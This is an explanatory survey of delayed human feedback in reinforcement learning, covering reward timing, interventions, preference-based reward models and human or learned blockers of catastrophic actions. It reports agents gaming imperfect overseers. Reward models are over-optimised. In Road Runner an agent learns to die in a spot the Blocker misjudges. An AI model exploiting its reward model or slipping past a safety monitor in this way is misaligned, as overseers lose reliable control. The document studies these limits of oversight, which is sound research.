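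The right shift varies with the trainer and the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) introduced Deep COACH, a version of COACH that uses a neural network. Deep COACH worked with a shift of one step, which in that task was just over a second, about five times as long as the TurtleBot's shift.

### When the agent assumes the wrong delay

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) studied what happens if the agent ignores or misjudges the feedback delay. A simulated trainer watched an agent in an eight-by-eight maze and sent +1 when a move reduced the distance to the goal and −1 otherwise. Each signal arrived at once with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. The maze also gave the agent rewards of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for every step. The researchers ran each method 30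 times.

One agent added each signal to the reward for its current step, as if there were no delay. When signals arrived immediately, it did better than an agent without a trainer. When they arrived late, the two agents did about equally well. Arakawa and colleagues write that ignoring the delay can have "negative" effects, though in this comparison it made the feedback useless but not clearly harmful.

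The same delay probabilities show how real harm could arise. Suppose again that good moves deserve +1 and bad moves −1. The table gives the average signal a good move would receive under four rules for assigning credit, with averaging like Deep TAMER's. A bad move would receive the same signal with the opposite sign.

| Where the agent puts the credit | Good and bad moves in random order | Good and bad moves alternate |
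|---|---|---|
| Current step | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Evenly over the last three steps | 0.33 | −0.07 |
| In proportion to the true probabilities | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Previous step | 0.60 | 0.20 |

If good and bad moves come in random order, ignoring the delay only weakens the feedback. But if they alternate, 60% of the praise for good moves arrives during the bad moves that follow, so the agent learns the reverse of what the trainer meant. A robot that repeatedly makes a mistake and corrects it would alternate this way.

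Arakawa and colleagues deliberately gave their own method, DQN-TAMER, the wrong delay distribution, with a probability of one third for each of the three delays. It still did better than the other methods. According to the table, however, an even spread is hardly better than ignoring the delay, so the method's success probably has another cause. DQN-TAMER keeps its model of the trainer's signals, $\hat{H}$, separate from its estimate $\hat{Q}$ of the maze's own rewards, and takes the action that maximises

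$$\alpha_q \hat{Q}(s,a) + \alpha_h \hat{H}(s,a)$$

The weight $\alpha_h$ starts at 1 and halves about every 6,900 steps. Misplaced feedback can therefore mislead the agent early on, but its influence fades over time, and it never enters $\hat{Q}$.

This protection also helped when the trainer left after 30 episodes. Deep TAMER, which learns only from the person, stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the maze. If all the household robot's rewards come from its owner, it lacks this protection because it has no other source for learning $\hat{Q}$. The test was also fairly mild, since no signal was more than two steps late and the agent was given that limit.

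### A continuous signal

Newer systems collect a continuous stream of feedback instead of separate presses. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a person moves a mouse along a scale from bad to good, and the agent reads a value at every step. The program then shifts the whole stream back in time by a constant amount, two seconds in a bowling game and one second in two maze games. A constant shift was the best of the four rules in the table above because most signals there had the same delay.

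Fifty people with no training in the tasks each gave ten minutes of feedback. In the maze games, where the agent had to find treasure or catch an opponent, its success rates were up to 30% higher than those of the same learning algorithm without human feedback. But Zhang and colleagues set the delays by trying the system themselves, and one value is unlikely to suit fifty people. In the game with an opponent, people who did better on a reflex test trained better agents. The researchers suggest that quicker feedback lined up better with the agent's actions. If someone responds half a second later than the set delay, this does little harm while the agent walks down a corridor, but at a junction the program applies her feedback about the turn to the steps after it.

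*Pref-GUIDE* uses the same recordings but addresses a different problem, which is that people's standards change during a session. They may praise an agent for exploring at first and later criticise it for the same thing. The method therefore compares scores only within five-second windows, assuming that the person's standard hardly changes in that time. Each window contains ten scores, which make 45 pairs. Scores that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as equal. The method then trains a reward model to reproduce the order of the scores rather than their absolute values.

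When the person's feedback was good, agents trained with these comparisons did better than agents trained to match the raw scores. Combining the reward models of many people worked well even when some of them gave poor feedback, but a household has only one or two people. The comparisons also don't correct the delay. The scores in a window are half a second apart, so if the assumed delay is wrong by one second, every score is matched to behaviour two positions away from the behaviour it was about.

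### Taking over too late

A person may also judge a robot by taking the controls, as in the imitation learning methods described earlier. In HG-DAgger, which relies on a person watching constantly, the robot copies what the person does after taking over instead of learning from a reward. The takeover also shows that something the robot did beforehand was wrong. As with a button press, the time of the person's reaction is known, but not which action prompted it.

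*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If a person takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid a tree at the last moment but may not learn to stay on the path.

In tests on a simulated humanoid, late takeovers by the expert reduced the reward by about a fifth compared with early ones. The expert was a program, because people find the humanoid too hard to control. Robots trained with HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data earned a reward of 4,165 when the expert took over early, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 when it took over late.

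An earlier method, EIL, treats the steps shortly before a takeover as bad and other steps as good. If the person may be very late, the window has to be long, and it then includes many harmless steps. Zhu and colleagues found that counting all of the last 30 steps as bad worked poorly. Their own method, *Learning from Delayed Intervention* (LfDI), asks the person to rate how late each takeover was:

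| Level | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent has made a small mistake, such as slowing down slightly |
| 2 | It will crash within ten steps, has slowed down a lot or has missed a clear chance to finish |
| 3 | The run will end in failure unless the person acts immediately |
| 4 | The agent has crashed, or the person can no longer prevent failure |

The method assumes that each action has a hidden cost, and that the person takes over once the total cost of the last $w$ steps exceeds a threshold given by the level. If one stretch of driving ended in a takeover at level 3, its total cost was more than 3. If the person watched another stretch at level 2 and didn't take over, its total cost was less than 2, so the first stretch was worse. But if the takeover was at level 1 and the person watched the other stretch at level 3, either stretch could have been worse.

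From many such pairs, the program learns a cost for each action in each state. If $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the total learned costs of two stretches, it sets the probability that stretch $i$ is the worse one to

$$\frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i} + e^{C_j}}$$

and adjusts the costs to make the known comparisons as likely as possible. Nobody says which action caused a takeover, but actions that keep appearing in the worse stretches end up with high costs. The comparisons alone leave too much room for unrealistic costs. The program therefore also adds random changes to the expert's actions and trains the cost to equal the size of each change. Without this addition, 99% of runs failed in a highway test. The robot finally learns to copy the person where she was in control and to avoid costly actions everywhere.

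People acted as the experts in three driving simulations. A run counted as a failure if the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side. The failure rates were:

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| EIL | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |

On the highway, LfDI's cars also travelled 928 units on average, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger, although they drove slightly more slowly. This task had the most takeovers, over 2,200. At the intersection, the difference between the methods was only slightly larger than the variation in the results. The benefit was also smaller in the humanoid test, where LfDI earned a reward of 3,863 with late takeovers. That recovers about three-fifths of the reward HG-DAgger lost to the delay, but the standard deviations were around 300.

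Part of the highway result comes from extra data. LfDI also used runs that nobody supervised and automatically labelled their crashes as level 4. Without these runs, 50% of its attempts failed, still far below 85%.

The method also depends on accurate ratings. Zhu and colleagues gave each person a target level of lateness before a run, then asked for the actual level after each takeover. When they trained LfDI on the targets instead of the ratings, highway failures rose from 34% to 58%, which erased nearly half its advantage over HG-DAgger. At five seconds each, 2,200 ratings take the person about three hours, on top of the watching and the interruptions. She can give them all at the end if she still remembers how late she was or has a recording.

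### Delays that depend on what the person sees

Every method so far works best if the delay is unrelated to the quality or difficulty of the action. But people take longer to judge close cases than obvious ones, so a window that fits feedback on obvious mistakes will credit feedback on subtle ones to later steps. These errors don't average out. If the robot always aligns a sleeve and then folds it, and its owner is slow to notice poor alignment, the robot will attribute her criticism to the fold every time.

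Trust can also lengthen the delay. In the driving tests, people who saw the car make a mistake sometimes waited to see whether it would recover. Zhu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as a policy improves, and they raised the target level during training to imitate it. If so, a robot with a fixed window would match feedback to actions less accurately as its policy improved.

A person who is doing something else may also respond differently. Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, asked 13 people to train a simulated robot arm. In one condition, participants controlled the robot by flexing a wrist and gave feedback with the other hand. They gave less feedback in this condition than when feedback was their only task, and the data suggest that its timing may also have changed. So if a robot measures its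 owner's feedback delay while she sits and watches, that measurement may be wrong when she is cooking.

The robot could re-estimate the delay from reactions with an obvious cause, such as a dropped plate. But people react much faster to a dropped plate than to a badly aligned sleeve, so the estimate would be too short for the sleeve. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes a system that pauses after every step to let the person respond. This makes it clear which step the feedback is about, but at 20 steps a second, a one-second pause after each step would turn one minute of work into 21 minutes.

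### Feedback about the next action

Some people give feedback in advance. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report an experiment in a simulated kitchen in which users meant some of their rewards to guide what the agent did next. If an owner says "good" as the robot reaches towards the right shelf, she may be encouraging it to put the plate there. TAMER gives no weight to what the robot does after the signal or in the 0.2 seconds before it, so it would credit her praise to whatever the robot did before reaching for the shelf.

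Mathewson and Pilarski instead spread each signal forwards in time, reasoning that the steps after a reward probably also help the agent towards its goal. This would catch some feedback of this kind, but it makes the error worse when the person is reacting to a past action. A signal's arrival time can't show which kind of feedback the person meant.

Giving users a separate way to guide the agent removes the need to guess what a reward refers to. In the kitchen experiment, users could also point at an object to direct the agent's attention, and this worked better than rewards alone. The agent must then be able to identify which actions will take it to the object. This is easy when the user points at a plate on a table, but harder when the instruction is something like "neater".

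### Feedback that fades

People give less feedback as a session goes on, and less of it is positive. This may be because they get tired or because they expect more of an agent that has improved. MacGlashan and colleagues tested the second explanation by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. The dog behaved badly, fairly well or very well in the first two rounds, and always fairly well in the third. People scored each step from −50 to 50. The first step of the third round was the same in every case, but its average score was +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after fairly good behaviour and −10.8 after very good behaviour.

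A late score can be out of date even if the robot matches it to the right action. For example, an owner may praise a fold that was an improvement at noon, but only send that praise in the evening, after the robot has learned to do better.

Fading praise can also make a TAMER agent unlearn good behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues first trained the TurtleBot with many quick rewards to stay still when it saw a ball. They then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove forward. The single reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still to below its estimate for driving forward.

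COACH avoids this because any praise makes the action more likely. It treats a signal as an estimate of the *advantage*,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ and $V^\pi$ is the expected return from following the current policy $\pi$. Once the robot reliably takes the best action, the two are equal and the advantage is zero. The owner can then stop praising it, and silence leaves the policy as it is. With GUIDE's continuous scale, silence is harder to recognise, because a mouse that she has left in the middle looks the same as a neutral opinion.

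Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally with three kinds of feedback: scores for the action itself, judgements of whether the action matches the policy the person wants, and estimates of the advantage. Their paper, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, proves that an episodic version converges with all three. An owner who presses a button is unlikely to know which kind she is giving, and may switch between them as the robot improves.

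## When the agent acts faster than a person can respond

Identifying which action a signal refers to doesn't make the signal arrive sooner. If an agent takes 20 actions a second and a person takes one second to respond, the response arrives 20 actions late, and raising the query cost from 2 to 50 doesn't shorten that delay. In the model of Krueger and colleagues, the agent only has to decide whether an answer is worth the query cost, because the model assumes that someone can always answer immediately, which no person can do at this speed.

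The robot also takes too many actions for one person to judge. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) watched a program play the video game Pong and took 0.8 seconds on average to judge each observation. At that rate, one person can judge only 75 of the robot's 1,200 actions each minute. Sixteen people taking turns could keep up, but each judgement would still arrive 16 actions late.

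### Pausing the agent

The robot could stop and wait. If it takes $f$ actions a second and pauses for $\tau$ seconds at a share $p$ of them, its work takes

$$1 + p f \tau$$

times as long. At 20 actions a second, a one-second pause after one action in a hundred turns a minute into 72 seconds, which many owners would accept.

When the agent stops to wait for an answer, the lost time becomes part of the query cost. Suppose the robot folds a towel every 30 seconds and earns a reward of 0.7 for each. Waiting ten minutes would lose it 14 in reward, while continuing with the worse folding method would lose only 4. Pausing makes sense when one wrong action could do far more damage than a bad fold.

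Pausing to ask a person also requires a situation that won't change much before they answer. A chess position stays the same while the agent waits, but if a robot heating a pan of milk stops to ask, the milk keeps heating. A car on a motorway can't stop to have a person check its steering.

Software is often easier to pause. Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026), in *Reinforced Agent*, studied a language model that carries out requests by calling other programs, for example to book a flight. A second language model checked each call before it ran and could send it back for correction up to five times. The average times were:

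| Test | Without reviewer | With reviewer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 1.27 s | 7.87 s | 6.2 |
| Whole conversations | 158.7 s | 384.3 s | 2.4 |

The ratio is lower for conversations mainly because each turn already took about four seconds without the reviewer. Conversations had about 40 turns, so the reviewer added about 5.6 seconds per turn, not much less than the 6.6 seconds it added per single request. A human reviewer who needed 30 seconds per turn would add about 20 minutes to each conversation.

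In return, the success rate in conversations rose from 48.7% to 55.8%. All of this gain came from telecom support, where success rose from 41.2% to 64.0%, while it fell slightly in airline and retail tasks. The reviewer introduced errors as well as correcting them. On single requests, it sometimes rejected a correct call as incomplete because the results were missing, although a call has no results until it runs.

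Waiting can also slow the person down. In *Impact of delayed response on wearable cognitive assistance* (Olguín Muñoz, Klatzky and colleagues, 2021), 40 students built Lego models with a program that watched them through a camera and gave the next instruction after each step. When the program reacted slowly, the students also did their own part of the work more slowly. Using the same data, *Realistic modeling of human timings for Wearable Cognitive Assistance* (Olguín Muñoz, Klatzky and colleagues, 2022) put this slowdown at 12% when feedback took about 2.5 seconds and 26% when it took 4.5 seconds. The slowdown lasted for at least four steps after the program sped up again.

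The students were following instructions rather than judging a robot, but an owner who has to wait for the robot between questions may lose her rhythm in the same way. If she does, $\tau$ grows as the robot gets slower.

### Judging a recording later

If the robot may ask about past actions, it can keep working and let its owner judge a recording in the evening. But if the recording leaves out something important, the robot can learn the wrong policy, even if the owner judges what she sees without error.

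Suppose one shirt in five has a stain that the camera misses. Folding a clean shirt earns 0.7, folding a stained one loses 1, and putting any shirt back in the wash earns 0.5. An owner at the table would give folding an average score of

$$0.8 \times 0.7 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.36$$

so a robot that can't see stains would learn to wash every shirt again, which is the best it can do. An owner who watches the recordings sees only clean shirts and scores every fold 0.7, so the robot learns to fold them all. She could correct for this if she knew how many shirts were stained, but she has no way to find out from the recordings.

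A person can also judge an action that the robot has only described or simulated. The owner can reject "pour water on the burning oil" at a quiet moment, without anyone trying it. However, a description contains only what somebody thought to put in it. If the robot's simulation wrongly shows the fire going out, she will be judging a result that would not happen.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used recordings to train agents that needed far more practice than anybody could watch. People watched two clips at a time, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal or said they couldn't compare them. The agents learned from 700 human comparisons in simulated robot tasks and 5,500 in Atari games. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

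The paid raters took three to five seconds per comparison. At 20 actions a second, two 1.5-second clips contain 60 actions, so a rater who compares them in four seconds reviews 15 actions a second instead of 1.25. Each answer provides less information about individual actions, because it indicates only which clip has the higher total reward.

With the raters' time in mind, Christiano and colleagues used the shortest clips for which the time needed to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. The agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level of the game Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Longer clips might have helped, but each judgement would then have covered more actions and taken more time.

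### A reward model that answers at once

When people judge recordings, the robot gets no rewards until somebody has watched them. Christiano and colleagues avoided this delay by training a model to predict rewards from people's comparisons of short clips. They fitted the model with the same formula that Zhu and colleagues later used to learn the penalties for driving mistakes. The agent practised and learned from the predicted rewards while people compared clips from its recent practice and a program refitted the model to all the comparisons so far. The agent got a reward at every step and never waited for a person.

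In the simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents given the true reward. Results in the Atari games were more mixed.

The weakness is that training steers the agent towards behaviour that the reward model overrates. Suppose the robot can fold a shirt in 100 ways, all worth 0.5, and the reward model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 100 predictions will be about 0.75. The model is right on average across all the folds, but once the robot has learned to use only the top-rated one, the model overrates what the robot does by about 0.25. The errors can be much larger for behaviour that people have never judged, as with the robot that watered cacti in the unwatched half of the room.

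Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and no later comparisons corrected it. In their main experiments, people therefore kept judging throughout training, though less and less often. By the time the agent had practised twice as long, they answered questions about half as often.

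Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how often a reward model needs fresh judgements. They trained a small language model to write short stories. A copy of the same model graded the stories, and a much stronger model, the "expert", stood in for a person and graded some of them in detail. Training on the small grader's scores at first raised the expert's scores too, but within a few hundred steps the expert's scores began to fall while the small grader's kept rising. Ye and Benton found this effect, called *over-optimisation*, hard to reverse.

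They compared several ways of updating the grader with the expert's feedback. The last column shows how much of the improvement from training on the expert's own scores each method achieved:

| How the grader learned from the expert | Expert judgements, compared with using the expert throughout | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't | Only to check when to stop | 8% |
| Grading guide in its instructions, rewritten between rounds | About 50 times fewer | Up to 35% |
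| Repeated retraining on few judgements | Up to 20 times fewer | About 80% |
| Repeated retraining on many judgements | 3 times fewer | 100% |

The retrained graders could go 500 or 800 training steps between updates without new feedback, because they learned from the expert's written reasons. A grader trained only on the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round, even though each update had made it accurate again on the stories being written at that point. A supervisor who explains her scores may therefore be able to let the agent run for longer before giving new feedback.

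Even with these savings, a human expert would have a lot of work to do. Using the expert throughout took on the order of 100,000 judgements. If a person needed ten minutes to read and assess each story, that would take nearly 17,000 hours, and a twentieth of the judgements would still take more than 800. Real experts may also be less consistent than a language model. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. In the second task, planning experiments for AI safety research, retraining achieved the full improvement with a tenth of the judgements.

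### Training on answers about an older policy

Even when a reward model does the scoring, the policy can change between an action and the update that uses its score. Usually, a language model in training writes a batch of responses, a reward model scores them, and a program updates the language model before it writes more. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed writing and updating at the same time during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This makes better use of the computers, but each score is then for a response from an earlier version of the model. According to *PipelineRL* (2025), the same study found that methods designed to learn from a fixed set of comparisons work better with such old data.

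A standard correction weights each old response by how likely the current version is to write it, relative to the version that wrote it. A response that has become twice as likely counts double. As the versions drift apart, the weights become very uneven. The usual formula for *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, gives 100 for one hundred equally weighted responses, but only about 4 if one has a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1. That one response then has about half the total weight in the update. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a falling effective sample size reliably predicts noisy updates. Its method makes smaller updates when the effective sample size falls, and kept training stable on data up to 128 steps old.

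In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which training with GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, breaks down without such corrections. In their experiments, the copy of the model that writes responses gets the latest version only once every $S$ updates. The largest learning rate $\eta$ that kept training stable was roughly proportional to $1/S$, so refreshing the copy half as often means the learning rate can be only about half as large.

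Above that limit, the reward rose for a while and then dropped abruptly, after a number of updates roughly proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Halving the learning rate may therefore only postpone the collapse, and a long run of rising rewards doesn't prove that training is stable.

An automatic checker supplied the rewards in these experiments, so they were never late. A slow supervisor would create the same mismatch if the program kept updating while she thought. If it updates once a minute and she takes an hour to answer, her answer is about a policy that is 60 updates old. The results of Song and colleagues suggest taking smaller steps in that case, though they did not test human feedback. With smaller steps, the program would also take longer to correct its mistakes.

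### Learning from people who use the system

When users correct a system, the delay that affects them is how long it keeps making the same mistake. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines *correction lag* as the time from a piece of feedback until the system consistently gives corrected answers to questions with the same meaning. If a company retrains its system every midnight, a correction sent at nine in the morning has no effect for at least 15 hours. If 1,000 people an hour ask the question, 15,000 of them get the wrong answer before retraining starts, however accurate the system is afterward.

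*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) works in rounds of this kind. It extracts lessons from records of the model's use, trains the model on them, and redeploys the improved model to collect more records. The correction lag therefore lasts at least until the current round ends. The lessons worked much better than the raw records. It was critical that they came from the model's own experience, which also suggests that feedback loses value when it concerns a different policy.

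An agent that stores corrections in memory doesn't have to wait for retraining. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), the agent's network never changes. After each task the agent gets a verdict, which can be as little as one bit indicating whether the final state of a database is correct, and it can use its memory to apply the lesson to later tasks. The correction lag can then be as short as one task. However, the agent gets no verdict while it works, so it can't use one to correct mistakes in the current task.

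Users also give feedback without being asked. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats the user's next message as possible feedback on the model's last response. One message may call for several changes that apply in different circumstances, or may justify no lasting change. If the robot's owner says "fold it more loosely" about a wool jumper, she probably doesn't mean her shirts. A system that immediately applies her comment to all her clothes has a very short correction lag, but it will probably fold her shirts too loosely.

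### Blocking harm before it happens

A late reward can teach an agent not to repeat an action, but it can't undo the action. Suppose a software agent with internet access sends the police a false tip, and nobody notices for two months. A penalty then may make such tips less likely, but the police will already have received the first one. Cutting off the agent's internet access beforehand would have prevented the tip, but also anything useful the agent did online.

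Saunders and colleagues tried blocking actions more selectively. Each time a game-playing agent proposed an action, a person saw the action and the situation before the agent could act. If the action would lead to a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe. In Pong, for example, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen.

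In *Trial without Error*, a person oversaw the agent for four and a half hours, with the Atari games slowed down so that the person could keep up. A classifier called the *Blocker*, trained to imitate the person's decisions, then took over at full speed for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Pong it also worked for other agents, including one previously trained to seek out the forbidden area. An agent that got large penalties but no blocking never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong this was because the agent stopped getting penalties once it had learned to avoid the forbidden area, and with further learning it gradually forgot to avoid the area and tried again. Penalties given after the harm may therefore have to be repeated, with new harm each time.

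Road Runner was harder because the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment on the first level and replaying part of it. Losing a life on that level was the catastrophe the Blocker was meant to prevent. The first Blocker worked well for 16 million frames, until the agent learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait to be killed there, a situation unlike the Blocker's training examples. Like the reward models, the Blocker was accurate on familiar behaviour, and training pushed the agent towards behaviour that the Blocker misjudged. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data, the death rate fell by a factor of 20 but did not reach zero.

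Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock, or over 300 working days of eight hours.

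Guarding a safer agent in this way therefore takes much more human labour. The researchers estimate that Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, would require a year or more of it. They suggest calling the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar or dangerous situations, or using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while somebody is watching.

Blocking at the last moment also works only if the agent can still avoid the catastrophe then. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that met this condition, and they rule out real-world tasks that are too fast for a person to step in. In the driving tests of Zhu and colleagues, people sometimes took the controls when a crash was already unavoidable. A learned Blocker reacts faster than a person, but it will learn to step in too late if its examples come from people who did.

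Saunders and colleagues suggest a way to use a slow supervisor when an action can wait. If a program detects that an action may lead to an unfamiliar situation, it blocks the action and sends it to a person, who decides later whether it was safe. The robot no longer needs an answer within a twentieth of a second and can do other work while it waits. This would suit moving a hot pan that can stay where it is or sending a message that can stay in an outbox. It can't help with a danger that the program wrongly classifies as familiar, because the program won't send that action to a person.
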